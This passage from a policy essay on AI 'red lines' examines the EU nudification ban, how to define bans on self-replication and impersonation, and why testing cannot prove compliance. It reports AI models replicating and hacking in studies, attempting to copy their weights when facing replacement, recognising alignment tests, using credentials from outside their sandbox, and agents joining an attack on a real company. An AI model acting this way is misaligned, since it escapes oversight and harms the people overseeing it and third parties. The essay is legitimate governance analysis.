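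The safeguards clause exists because nobody knows how to prevent every forbidden image. *Addition to the AI Act* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026), published by the human rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, supports the ban but argues that no provider can rule out circumvention. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann want to penalise companies that fail to install adequate safeguards, and to spare those whose safeguards a user can defeat only with considerable effort. They fear that the ban would otherwise endanger open-source development. The legislators also had a legal motive. They cite the limited duty on general-purpose providers as one reason the ban is a proportionate restriction of free expression and business.

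The Parliament's March version exempted systems with "effective safety measures". Seck and Maier complained that neither the Parliament nor the Council had explained which measures would be sufficient, and that providers might interpret "effective" differently. They wanted companies to describe how well their safeguards work in enough detail for independent experts to test the claims.

The final text is more detailed, but it still sets no measurable standard. Article 5 requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, while under the recital it is enough for safeguards to match the state of the art and "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the material. These requirements could be quite different. If users made a million attempts, a filter that blocked 99.9% of them would still let through 1,000 images. A provider could call that a sufficient reduction, but the people pictured would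 not call it reliable prevention.

When the ban took effect, the Commission's guidelines for the new bans were still a draft. Its February 2025 guidelines on Article 5 do not cover the new bans, as Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, points out. Companies therefore had to comply before they knew the Commission's final interpretation of the standard.

McNamara called the result an "outright ban". Sadia Berdaï, of Luxembourg's data protection authority, told Soares that it "is not a strict prohibition" because it depends on a system's intended purpose and how people use it. Both descriptions are partly right, since the ban is much stricter on apps built to undress people than on general image generators.

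EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper with Amnesty International and other groups, raised the opposite objection, that an unclear duty can push companies to filter too much. A cautious provider might block sexual health information or the lawful work of consenting adults, including sex workers. This is a version of Nussbaum's concern, because the public is unlikely to protest for people whose work it finds distasteful.

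The clause also made the ban cheap for companies to comply with. Markéta Gregorová, one of the Parliament's negotiators, told Soares that most AI providers already had measures against such images and would face minimal costs. The ban is therefore weak evidence that the public would still support a prohibition that took popular products off the market. Her colleague Sergey Lagodinsky said the required safeguards include filters on users' prompts. The World Economic Forum group hoped that red lines would force companies to go well beyond filters, and this ban, the most popular AI ban so far, may not do that.

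### What outrage finds and what it overlooks

The public was right about the harm. Even EDRi, which urged the Parliament to reject the whole package, described the abuse as real and severe. Public anger also prompted action where the official procedure had failed to. Apps that digitally undress people existed before Grok's new feature, and Marsh describes networks of X accounts that promoted them. The Commission could have dealt with these apps in its yearly review in August 2025, but the review did not take place.

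But the scandal had features that many AI harms lack. Anyone could see the pictures and recognise what was wrong with them, the victims were identifiable, and a famous company was responsible. An applicant rejected by a biased hiring program usually can't tell that the software treated her unfairly, and she has no comparable evidence to show a journalist.

The regulation that added the ban also postponed, from August 2026 to December 2027, the main requirements for high-risk systems used in areas such as employment, education and policing. Legislators argued that the technical standards were not ready. EDRi replied that the delay left people without protection, and accused politicians of using a popular ban to make a deregulatory package look better.

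EDRi also named practices that the legislators could have banned under Article 5 at the same time. Police and migration authorities may still use emotion recognition, and European companies may develop systems that are illegal in the EU for sale abroad. The group blamed a "selective recognition of harms" that favours people whose experiences attract political and media attention. Its members have campaigned on these issues for years and are hardly neutral, but the examples fit that explanation. The people affected are mostly migrants, suspects and foreigners, who have little influence on European elections.

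Public rejection is least useful for dangers that give no warning. Almost everyone would condemn using a model to grow a dangerous virus, but only specialist testing can show which models make that possible. Legislators who waited for a scandal as visible as Grok's might not act until the virus was already spreading.

The public can still judge such a danger once somebody describes it. Specialists could propose possible bans, and ordinary people could say whether the harm is intolerable, as long as they are also told what they would lose under the ban. The AI Act's yearly review could combine specialist proposals with public judgment, if the Commission does it on time and looks beyond the practices already in the news.

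## Can a forbidden behaviour be defined exactly?

Once the public has accepted a ban, someone has to define what it covers. "No self-replication without permission" looks like one of the easier bans to define. The World Economic Forum group conceded that some of its other candidate bans are hard to define, but raised no such doubt about this one.

### A backup, a rented server and a successor

A first version might read: "An AI system must not copy itself without permission."

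Suppose a company uses an AI agent to maintain its computers, and the agent makes a backup every night. The backup includes the agent's own weights, the billions of numbers, set by training, that determine how a model behaves. The agent has copied itself, perhaps without anyone's specific approval. But only the original is running, and the company wants the weights in its backup.

A ban that covered only running copies would make backups lawful, but it would also allow an agent to upload its weights to a public website, where a stranger could start a copy minutes later. A better rule would depend on who controls the copied file. An agent could then store its weights only where its operator can delete them.

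Suppose an agent answers customers' questions for an online shop. On a busy day it rents a second server on the shop's account and starts another copy of itself there. The shop told it to keep waiting times short and never mentioned copying. If permission to do a job includes permission to do whatever the job requires, an agent told to keep a service running may copy itself without limit. If a person has to approve every copy, the law forbids autoscaling, the routine technique of automatically starting and stopping copies of a program as demand changes. A compromise would let the operator approve a limit in advance, such as ten copies on the operator's own account.

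A ban on AI copying itself without a person's permission would not stop a criminal from releasing an AI worm, a program that breaks into one computer after another and copies itself to each. The criminal has approved every copy, so the ban must also require the consent of whoever owns the receiving machine.

A model that helps train its successor is the hardest of the three cases. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) came out of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. It would require "explicit human approval and assistance" whenever an AI system copies or improves itself, or builds a new system of similar or greater capability. Read literally, the statement forbids even an approved copy if no human helped make it.

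The wording also covers a lot of ordinary AI development. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), a report on a closed meeting of 76 experts in London, records the objection that AI systems already help to train other AI systems, so any limit would be contentious. The ban changes very little if one signature on a training run counts as approval, but requiring a person to approve each contribution an AI system makes would slow work on new models drastically.

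A ban on exact copies alone would leave developers free to work, but an agent could evade it by slightly retraining the copy. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) lists five ways a language model could reproduce, only one of which produces an exact copy by design. In another, a model trains a new one on its own answers. When Hintze tried this with a small model, the new model learned the instructions for replicating almost perfectly but only part of the original's knowledge. Hintze considers this method infeasible for large models for now, but anyone drafting a ban would still have to decide whether such a model counts as a copy.

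A version that deals with all three cases might read:

> An AI system must not put its own weights, or those of a model substantially derived from it, on any machine unless the machine's owner consents, doing so stays within limits that the system's operator approved in advance, and that operator can promptly delete the weights and shut down any running copy.

This wording allows the backup, the shop's second server and a new model that stays in the developer's data centre, and it prohibits the upload and the worm. But "substantially derived" and "promptly" are now vague, as "copy" was before.

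The new version still misses some real breaches. An agent that runs on a commercial model such as Claude has no access to the weights, which stay on the developer's servers, but it could start a thousand more agents on rented machines, all sending requests to the same model, without copying any weights. A drafter could extend the ban to every new agent that uses the same model, but the ban would then need another exception, because agents routinely start others to share a large task.

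The wording also forbids some harmless actions. For example, a hospital might ask its agent to install a copy of itself on a laptop for a clinic without internet access. Nobody at the hospital could promptly shut that copy down.

### What researchers have counted as replication

Researchers who test for self-replication also have to choose a definition. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that two freely downloadable models had crossed the line. The team, at Fudan University in Shanghai, noted that OpenAI and Google were then reporting the lowest level of replication risk for their own, stronger models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a set of tests called RepliBench, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives scores up to the summer of 2025.

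Two studies use stricter definitions. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes what agents did when another program kept shutting down the service they were running. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could break into another machine and set up a working copy of itself there.

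| Study | What counted as replication | What the researchers asked for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | A live, separate copy with the same functions, on the same device | Replication | 5 of 10 trials for one model, 9 of 10 for the other |
| AISI | No complete replication; separate skills such as buying computing power | Each task separately | Best score on 11 tests rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% by summer 2025 |
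| *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, looser measure | Launching any new instance of the service | An uninterrupted service | 18 of 21 model set-ups did so at least once |
| The same study, stricter measure | Creating a new, separate deployment | An uninterrupted service | 7 of 21 did so at least once |
| Air and colleagues | A copy on a hacked machine that answers requests | Hacking and replication | 0–33% for open models copying their own weights; 33% for GPT-5.4 and 81% for Claude Opus 4.6 copying another model's |

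In October 2026 Anthropic published its own results on self-replication. GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole process in simplified tests that left out some of the usual security steps, according to Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026). Reuters also reported that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could replicate but "struggled to complete the entire process", which makes sense only if replicating and completing the process are different achievements.

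### Whether the line has already been crossed

If the red line forbids a system that can make a running copy of itself when told to, models had crossed it by December 2024. Trials by Pan and colleagues showed that two models were able to replicate and that neither refused. But the researchers had told the models to replicate, so the trials do not show a breach of a ban on replicating without permission.

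The Fudan group's follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), contrasts its test of the whole process with the separate tasks used in earlier, more reassuring reports. Testing tasks separately can understate or overstate a model's ability to replicate. A model that fails an identity check when renting a server may still copy itself to a server it already has. But a model that succeeds at each of four independent stages 60% of the time completes all four only 13% of the time. AISI found models better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing a copy and keeping it running, and thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

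In the Shanghai study, nobody asked the models to replicate. One of Mistral's models launched a new instance in every trial but never created a separate deployment, so its score is 100% or 0%, depending on which of the two counts as replication. Many engineers would call launching a new instance autoscaling. The study's formal definition is stricter than either measure, because it requires the agent to copy its weights to other machines. GPT-4o created a separate deployment in 20% of trials, but it could not have copied its weights, which OpenAI keeps on its own servers.

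Air and colleagues came closest to what people fear, although they ordered the attack and the target machines had simple flaws and no further defences. Their most successful model, Claude Opus 4.6, installed the weights of a Qwen model rather than its own, so a ban limited to self-copying would not cover what it did, but a separate ban on hacking would. Self-spreading malware is already routine, and Bonifacic (2026), in *What Happens When AI Starts Self-Replicating?*, also considers the threat less novel than it seems.

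The success rates in that study also leave out refusals. One Qwen model refused in 77 of 124 runs and succeeded in nine, which is 19% of the runs it attempted but 7% of all runs. The higher figure is right for a ban on the capability, since somebody may find a way around the refusals. If the ban is on the behaviour, each refusal counts as compliance.

None of these studies documents an AI system copying its own weights, unasked, to a machine outside its operator's control. However, Air and colleagues cite earlier tests in which models sometimes tried to copy their weights to outside servers after learning they would be replaced. Those laboratory attempts are arguably the first breaches of a ban that covers attempts, but not of one limited to successful escapes.

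A regulator cannot simply borrow a definition from the leading companies. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic has dropped self-replication from the thresholds that trigger its stricter safeguards, and OpenAI has moved it to a research category that no longer affects releases. EU legislators also avoided the need for an exact definition. *Recital 110* of the AI Act mentions models that copy themselves or train other models among the risks developers should consider, but it bans neither.

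### Advice and impersonation

Weapons advice is harder to define because the same answer helps some people more than others. The IDAIS statement would forbid AI systems to "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction". A professor would learn nothing new from an explanation of why a cell culture keeps dying, but it may be what a beginner lacks. AISI found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that every leading model it tested answered questions about failed experiments better than human experts. Most people who ask such questions are students and scientists.

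A drafter could choose a reference user, such as a biology graduate with no laboratory experience, and measure how much more such users achieve with the model than without it. The experts in London suggested this kind of comparison for manipulation. It would produce a number that a law could use, but the number would describe the average member of the test group. A terrorist with two years of laboratory training might gain much more, and a chatbot usually can't distinguish between the two users.

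Impersonation also depends on what the other person knows. A chatbot that plays Napoleon for a history class deceives nobody, but using one to impersonate someone in a phone call to a bank might be fraud. One US Senate bill would prohibit using AI to impersonate any person "with the intent to defraud", according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). This condition protects the history teacher, but it concerns the intent of the person using the system, so the bill prohibits a use of AI without restricting the system's own behaviour.

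According to Steptoe's summary, another bill covers the impersonation of an "identifiable or imaginary individual". This would include a scammer who invents an army doctor instead of impersonating a real one. Without a further condition, it would also include a chatbot that plays Sherlock Holmes.

### Lists that never end

Each of these definitions needed a new clause for almost every case. In *PRISM Risk Signal Framework*, Lee (2026) argues that the additions never end, because a list of forbidden outputs has to cover every phrasing and every setting, and regulators usually add an entry only after something has gone wrong. Lee would instead draw red lines around a system's priorities, meaning the values it puts first and the evidence and sources it trusts.

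Lee measured these priorities by making seven models choose between pairs of options in invented dilemmas, about 397,000 times in all. A value's "win rate" is how often a model chose that value when a dilemma offered it. One proposed red line is a win rate of 95% or more for security, on the grounds that such a model would override people's freedom in medicine, law and education. Another is "power" appearing among a model's top five values.

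The test distinguished between models. GPT-5 nano chose security in 96.6% of the dilemmas that offered it and set off eight of the 27 warning signals, while four models appeared to be low-risk. But Lee acknowledges that nobody has yet validated the link between these rankings and what a model does when it answers freely. The thresholds also come from the same seven models, so a fault they all shared would look normal. Six of the seven put security first in dilemmas about defence, which suggests that priorities also depend on context. A regulator who knew that a model valued security most still wouldn't know whether the model would copy itself.

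*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* would instead list what a system may do. An agent could take actions with outside consequences only within limits that someone had authorised beforehand. A separate program would check each action and block any outside those limits, and a person would have to approve a restart. The shop's agent, for example, might be authorised to rent up to ten servers from one supplier. Nobody would need to define what counts as a copy, because the program would block an eleventh server whatever its intended use.

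This is a more promising way to deal with replication, but much of the difficulty shifts to deciding what to authorise. An agent with authority to "manage our cloud account" could still copy itself many times, while one that needs approval for every server is of little use on a busy day. The approach also does not protect against a criminal who authorises the worm, and it is less suited to weapons advice, where a single answer may do the harm. So far it is only a design, and the paper reports no working version, experimental data or measured improvement in safety.

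Participants in London discussed a blunter limit on authority, which would bar advanced models from the hardware they run on and from large financial or cloud services. That would stop the shop's agent from renting even one server. Some participants also warned that a capable model might persuade someone to get it that access.

### Exact rules or broad standards

Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit of 50 km/h, from standards, such as a duty to drive carefully. A rule against replication might forbid an AI agent from starting more than ten copies of itself without a named person's approval. A standard might forbid replication beyond effective human control and leave the regulator to decide what that means.

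A developer can check its product against the rule before release, and two inspectors should reach the same verdict. But the rule allows an agent to start nine copies on hacked machines and forbids it to start eleven on its operator's own servers. The standard treats both cases sensibly and would also cover methods of copying that nobody has thought of yet, but the developer may not know what the regulator will decide. After the AI Act had entered into force, the European Commission wrote that its regulatory considerations on AI agents were "only preliminary at this stage".

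This uncertainty matters more as the penalty rises. A company can reasonably accept a vague duty if a mistake leads to a warning, but Russell's penalties are removal from the market and a fine of a tenth of annual revenue. A broad standard could also allow regulators to return to weighing benefits against risks, if they began to find control "effective" whenever a product was popular.

For self-replication, the better choice is probably a standard in the statute, supplemented by exact rules from the regulator. The legislature would ban copies that no responsible person can shut down. The regulator would list cases that always breach the ban, such as copying to a machine without its owner's consent, and cases that never do, such as backups and approved autoscaling. It would add to both lists as new methods appeared. The lists would still be incomplete, but the statutory ban would still apply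 to an agent that found a gap in them and escaped.

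## Can developers show that their systems will comply?

Even when a red line is defined exactly, the developer still has to show that its system won't cross it. The 2024 IDAIS statement puts that burden on developers and suggests they could meet it with rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs.

More than 300 prominent figures now support the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, up from just over 200 when it began in September 2025. Its first supporters included senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but not the chief executives, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. The call asks for "clear and verifiable" red lines. Verifying compliance is probably harder than making the red lines clear, because the developer of a large language model can't predict how it will respond to a request that nobody has tried.

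### Proofs, safety cases and tests

A formal proof is a series of logical steps that establishes what a program will do for every possible input, including untested ones. Engineers have written such proofs for compilers and for the core of an operating system. In a 2023 essay, Russell values proofs partly because a regulator can question their assumptions. A critic, whose comments appear with the essay in the blog post *Red Lines*, objects that a regulator would stop following a proof after a dozen pages. But a computer can check the steps, so the regulator only has to examine the assumptions and the conclusion.

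Stating the conclusion to be proved is harder. *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) proved several facts about neural networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. One was that, within a given range of distances and speeds, a network would not report that the way was clear when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching. Each network had only 300 artificial neurons and took five numbers as input, so "straight ahead" could be defined as a range of angles. A large language model has billions of weights and accepts any text. No formula identifies the texts that would help somebody build a biological weapon, so nobody can yet state what a proof would have to show.

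Self-replication is better suited to formal proof, because a rule about it can refer to files and machines. The developer might not need to prove anything about the model. Suppose the online shop's agent can rent servers only by sending orders through a small separate program. An engineer could prove that this program never passes on more than ten orders, whatever the model writes. The proof would assume that the agent has no other way to reach outside machines, such as an unnoticed flaw in the shop's network.

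A safety case can combine proofs with weaker evidence. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes several arguments a developer could make. The developer might argue that its system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, or that it would behave well even though it could do harm. Setting out the argument lets a reviewer see which conclusions no longer hold if one piece of evidence turns out to be flawed.

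But the format doesn't make the evidence stronger. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that testing alone cannot provide very high confidence, and that engineers need a thorough understanding of a system's internal design. Developers of large language models do not have that understanding. They can't get it by asking the model, because, as Reed and colleagues point out, a model's account of its own reasoning may be plausible but untrue.

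Developers therefore rely mainly on tests, which require no knowledge of how the system works.

### Three million clean tests

Suppose a system breaks a rule in a fraction *p* of its uses. If the tests are independent, the probability that *n* of them all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. A developer with a clean record can be 95% confident that *p* is below the value at which such a record would have had only a 5% chance:

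(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%. To show that the rate is below one in a million, a developer needs about three million tests without a failure. If one test fails, the developer needs about 4.7 million in total.

One in a million sounds tiny, but the expected number of failures is the failure rate multiplied by the number of uses, as *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) sets out. For a service with a billion uses a day, the figures are:

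| Clean tests | Highest failure rate still possible, at 95% confidence | Breaches a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 520 | 0.57% | 5.7 million |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 1.5 million |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

These are upper limits. A system that passed 520 tests may never break the rule, but the tests can't show that. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) makes the same point, that "zero is not a rate", about a coding flaw that typically did not appear in 2,000 runs of a model.

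Russell has suggested that impersonating a human might be tolerable once a month. If that limit applied to the whole service, it would allow one breach in 30 billion uses, and the developer would need about 90 billion tests without a breach to show compliance.

A large company can generate three million short answers for testing. A service with a billion uses a day produces that many in less than five minutes. But the company also has to judge the answers, and an automatic judge with one false alarm per 1,000 answers would leave 3,000 for people to check. Agents take much longer to test. If each task took an hour, three million would take more than 340 years of running time, though a company could run many at once. For multi-step tasks, a test with no failures puts an upper limit on the overall risk only if the tester also has a model of how much harm each failure would cause, according to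 *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026).

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean test record should change a regulator's beliefs about a model. Suppose the model gives harmful answers to either one prompt in 1,000 or one in 2,000, and the regulator thinks the two rates equally likely. By Kaur's figures, after 520 prompts with no harmful answers, the regulator should still give the worse rate a 44% chance. If the two rates were one in 100 and one in 200, the worse rate would have about a 7% chance after the same test. Tests of ordinary size are therefore good evidence about common failures but very weak evidence about rare ones.

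Improving a test can help more than adding prompts to it. Kaur, who works for a security firm, imagines a team of attackers who would succeed against 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones. One failed attempt by that team would provide about as much evidence of safety as 4,400 routine prompts. Kaur chose these percentages for illustration, so a regulator would first have to find out how often a real team succeeds against each kind of model.

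Another method is to alter a model so that it fails more often, measure the failures, and estimate the original model's failure rate from the trend. This takes much less work than running millions of tests, but the developer has to assume the trend holds at rates too low to check.

### Why tests are not samples of real use

All these calculations assume that each test is an independent draw from the situations in which the system will be used after release, but tests of AI systems rarely are. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that developers typically test hundreds or thousands of requests while users send billions a day, and that users' requests may also be more likely to cause failures. Testers write the requests they can think of, and they may not anticipate a user who writes in a regional dialect, pastes in a damaged file or carries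 on a conversation for six hours.

Many tests also resemble one another. The stress-testing experiments collected 9,000 answers from each model, but to only 90 prompts. Repeating a prompt 100 times can catch a model that refuses 99 times and then complies, but it reveals little about how the model would respond to a prompt outside those 90.

Attackers are a more serious problem because they don't choose requests at random. If one request in a million gets past a model's safeguards, an ordinary user will probably never send it, but an attacker who finds it can reuse it and post it online, where thousands of other people can copy it. The failure rate the developer measured before release then no longer applies.

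The system itself may also behave differently in a test. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests and to limit their pollution properly only then. A language model may recognise a test without being programmed to. In a December 2026 report, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, the UK's AI Security Institute found that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended.

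Even if a model's reasoning includes the possibility that it is being tested, its behaviour doesn't necessarily change. But a regulator who sees a clean test record can't tell whether the model behaves well in general or only in tests, and more tests of the same sort won't help.

### Reactors and medicines

Russell's essay compares AI with nuclear power. Nuclear regulations define "core damage", in which a reactor's fuel overheats and is no longer intact. Russell writes that operators must prove that the expected time before core damage exceeds a minimum. *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026) lists the figures. The US objective is no more than one such accident in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. Canada, China and South Korea aim for no more than one in 100,000 years for new plants, and the Netherlands sets a limit of one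 in a million years.

Regulators are less strict in practice than Russell suggests. Many of these figures are objectives that guide a regulator's judgement, and regulators in Belgium, Germany, Spain and Sweden specify no figure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has its own figure, but an NRC policy paper says that safety goals are to be used generally and "not to make specific licensing decisions".

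Nobody can run a reactor for a million years to check the number, so engineers calculate it from the failure rates of pumps, valves and generators. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, compared such calculations with the accident record. By the end of 2012, commercial reactors had operated for 15,247 reactor-years and had eight core-damage accidents, about one in every 1,900 reactor-years. At the rate in the US objective, there would have been one or two. The count includes old designs and treats the three damaged reactors at Fukushima separately, so it doesn't show how safe a new plant is. But Raju argues that the record rules out manufacturers' claims of less than one accident in a million reactor-years, even if safety has improved a great deal.

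Fukushima also shows how such a calculation can go wrong. The tsunami disabled 12 of the site's 13 backup generators at once. If each generator had a one-in-ten chance of failing in a given year, and the failures were independent, the chance of 12 failing together would be about one in 100 billion.

Russell recognises this danger and gives the example of two tubes that may fail together because the same company made them. AI systems are an extreme case because every copy of a model has the same weights, so a request that defeats one copy will probably defeat all of them. A developer might add a second model to monitor the first, but if both were trained on similar data, they may make the same mistakes.

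The NRC has kept using these calculations. In a paper for the agency on the questions Fukushima raised, Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) call them an important tool for decisions. That is reasonable, because a calculation can reveal a weak pump even if its estimate of the total risk is wrong. Language models have no equivalent, because nobody can list the ways they fail.

Russell has acknowledged that the risk of human extinction is very difficult to estimate reliably, partly because "we don't understand how these systems work". He said this in December 2025, in testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, according to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*. His limit of one in 100 million a year is much stricter than any of the nuclear limits, and there is no way to measure a system against it.

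AI regulators have the advantage that data on deployed systems accumulates quickly. The nuclear industry took half a century to accumulate 15,000 reactor-years, while a popular chatbot is used a billion times a day. For frequent, minor breaches such as claiming to be human, monitoring after release would soon provide more data than nuclear engineers have ever had, but it would not help with a breach that must never happen even once.

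Russell also compares AI with medicines, which companies prove safe by statistical sampling. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) follows an international standard for drugs used long-term to treat conditions that aren't life-threatening. Under this standard, set out in the FDA's *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995), about 1,500 people should take the drug before approval, at least 100 of them for a year. If none of those 100 has a serious reaction, the true rate over a year is probably no higher than 3%, by the same 3/n calculation.

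Drug trials provide much weaker proof than a red line would need. Under the standard, trials need not characterise reactions that affect fewer than one patient in 1,000. The FDA's *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005) acknowledges that some risks will appear only once tens of thousands or even millions of people use a drug. The agency still approves the drug if its benefits are large enough, and tolerates more uncertainty about a drug that does something no other drug can.

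A red line rules out accepting a small risk of harm in exchange for a benefit, as patients do with medicines. Someone with cancer may sensibly accept a drug that carries a small risk of liver failure, and the patient who benefits is also the one at risk. If a chatbot helps one user in a billion to start an epidemic, the people who fall ill are not the users who benefit from it. The comparison with medicines supports making developers test before release, but not demanding near-certainty that their systems will comply.

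### What the 2026 results do to a safety case

A developer might argue in a safety case that its model lacks the ability to cross a line. The Chinese company Moonshot tried to reduce the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so general progress added far more skill than Moonshot took away. Moonshot could not have used the result to show that the model is unable to hack.

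AI systems may already violate a proposed ban on superhuman persuasion. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. That is superhuman if the ban compares systems with typical experts, but it may not be if the ban compares them with the most persuasive person who ever lived. Under the first standard, developers would have to make their products less persuasive, which might be hard to do without also making them worse at explaining things.

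A developer could argue that controls around a model would contain it, instead of arguing that the model lacks an ability. Recent Claude models have become much easier to contain. Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 used files or login details from outside its test sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, in 3.1% of scenarios, against 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. Anthropic had deliberately weakened the sandbox, so the rate in ordinary use is probably lower. Still, 3.1% would be tens of thousands of times too high for a regulator who wanted a rate of one in a million.

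In July, OpenAI's agents broke into a real company, Hugging Face, during an evaluation. This shows that the problem is not confined to artificial tests. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by the independent evaluator METR, found that about 700 supposedly isolated agents joined the attack. These agents plainly crossed Russell's line on hacking. The incident also undermines the statistics, because results from cooperating agents are not independent.

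Developers can still argue that a model would not cross a line even if it could. That argument depends almost entirely on how the model behaves in tests, and therefore on whether it behaves the same way when it doesn't suspect it is being tested.

The fall from 39% to 3.1% between models from the same company is a large improvement. But these results measure how often systems fail, and a red line requires evidence that they won't fail.

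### Laws that demand the impossible

Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, argued in *The Morality of Law* (1964) that a ruler can fail to make law by requiring what people cannot do. He conceded that asking for too much can be useful, as when a good teacher sets pupils a task slightly beyond them and praises them for getting close. But an official can't treat a legal duty that way. When someone fails to do the impossible, the official must either punish them unjustly or ignore the breach, which teaches everyone that the law won't be enforced as written.

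If Russell is right that no large language model can demonstrate compliance with his four bans, a legislature that enacted them now would force the regulator to withdraw all such models or find reasons to exempt them.

Legislators have sometimes set standards that seemed impossible to meet, an approach lawyers call technology-forcing, and companies have mostly met them. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 required new cars to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons by the 1975 model year, and 90% less nitrogen oxide by 1976. Manufacturers risked a penalty of up to $10,000 for each car that broke the rules. Edmund Muskie, the senator who led work on the bill, told colleagues that industries might have to do what seemed impossible at the time.

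The deadlines did not hold. In *International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the D.C. Circuit told the Environmental Protection Agency to reconsider its refusal to give manufacturers another year. The judges observed that the agency would never really shut down an industry that supported about one in seven American jobs. They also worried that relaxing the limits at the last moment would reward the slowest company and penalise Ford, which seemed to be ahead.

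The agency granted the extra year. After further delays, the hydrocarbon limit took full effect in 1980 and the carbon monoxide limit in 1981. Congress weakened the nitrogen oxide limit in 1977, and cars didn't have to start meeting the original figure until 1994. Even so, the pressure led carmakers to fit most new American cars with catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases, from the 1975 model year.

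Supporters of red lines can fairly cite this as a success, since the industry met a standard it had said it couldn't meet, though about five years late. But regulating car exhaust was easier than regulating AI because inspectors could measure exhaust in grams per mile, engineers already had a promising device, and Congress required a 90% reduction, which still allowed the remaining 10%. Anthropic's reduction from 39% to 3.1% in its sandbox test, a drop of about 92%, would satisfy a law written like the Clean Air Act but fall far short of a red line.

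As the court's remark about jobs suggests, the more people depend on chatbots at work, the less believable it becomes that a government would remove them all. Developers who expect a reprieve then have less reason to prepare. A legislature could reduce this problem by setting a measurable limit for each behaviour, tightening it on fixed dates and deciding in advance who may grant a delay. This would probably work for impersonation, but it is harder to defend for biological weapons, because each intermediate limit would permit some of the breaches the ban is meant to prevent.

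The EU avoided Fuller's problem of laws that are impossible to obey by requiring general-purpose providers to have only "reasonable and adequate" safeguards under its nudification ban. Providers can meet that requirement, but they don't have to prove that their systems will comply.

### Complying by not building

Russell has a more direct answer to Fuller. At the launch of the *Global Call*, he said companies can comply by "not building AGI until they know how to make it safe" (The Verge, *A ‘global call for AI red lines’ sounds the alarm*, 22 September 2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks. Russell added that nuclear developers did not build power plants until they had some idea how to stop them from exploding.

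The reply answers the objection that compliance is impossible. Companies don't have to sell language models, so they can always obey a ban by keeping their products off the market. Fuller himself accepted that the law may make people who use dynamite pay for any damage it causes, however careful they were, because they know the terms before they start.

But the reply turns a ban on a behaviour into a ban on a technology. If no large language model can meet the standard of proof, a law against systems that help build biological weapons forbids all such models, including one that a school uses to mark homework. Russell's reply also refers to AGI, while his four bans would apply to chatbots already on sale. A company that gave up all work on AGI would still have to show that its current chatbot will never defame anyone.

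Some campaigners openly ask for a ban on technology, so people who sign can see roughly what they would be giving up. Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI* calls on governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. It would also forbid designs that let a system copy itself or resist shutdown.

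The critic who annotated Russell's essay thinks the whole approach is backwards, because nobody could have made aircraft safe before anyone knew how to build one, and pilots died while engineers learned. Most engineering develops this way, which suggests that a ban on building might also prevent the research that would make compliance possible. But the argument is much weaker for a system that could help cause a pandemic. Early aircraft accidents mostly killed people who had chosen to fly, a few at a time, and engineers could examine the wreckage. With such a system, other people would bear most of the risk, and the first accident might be the worst.

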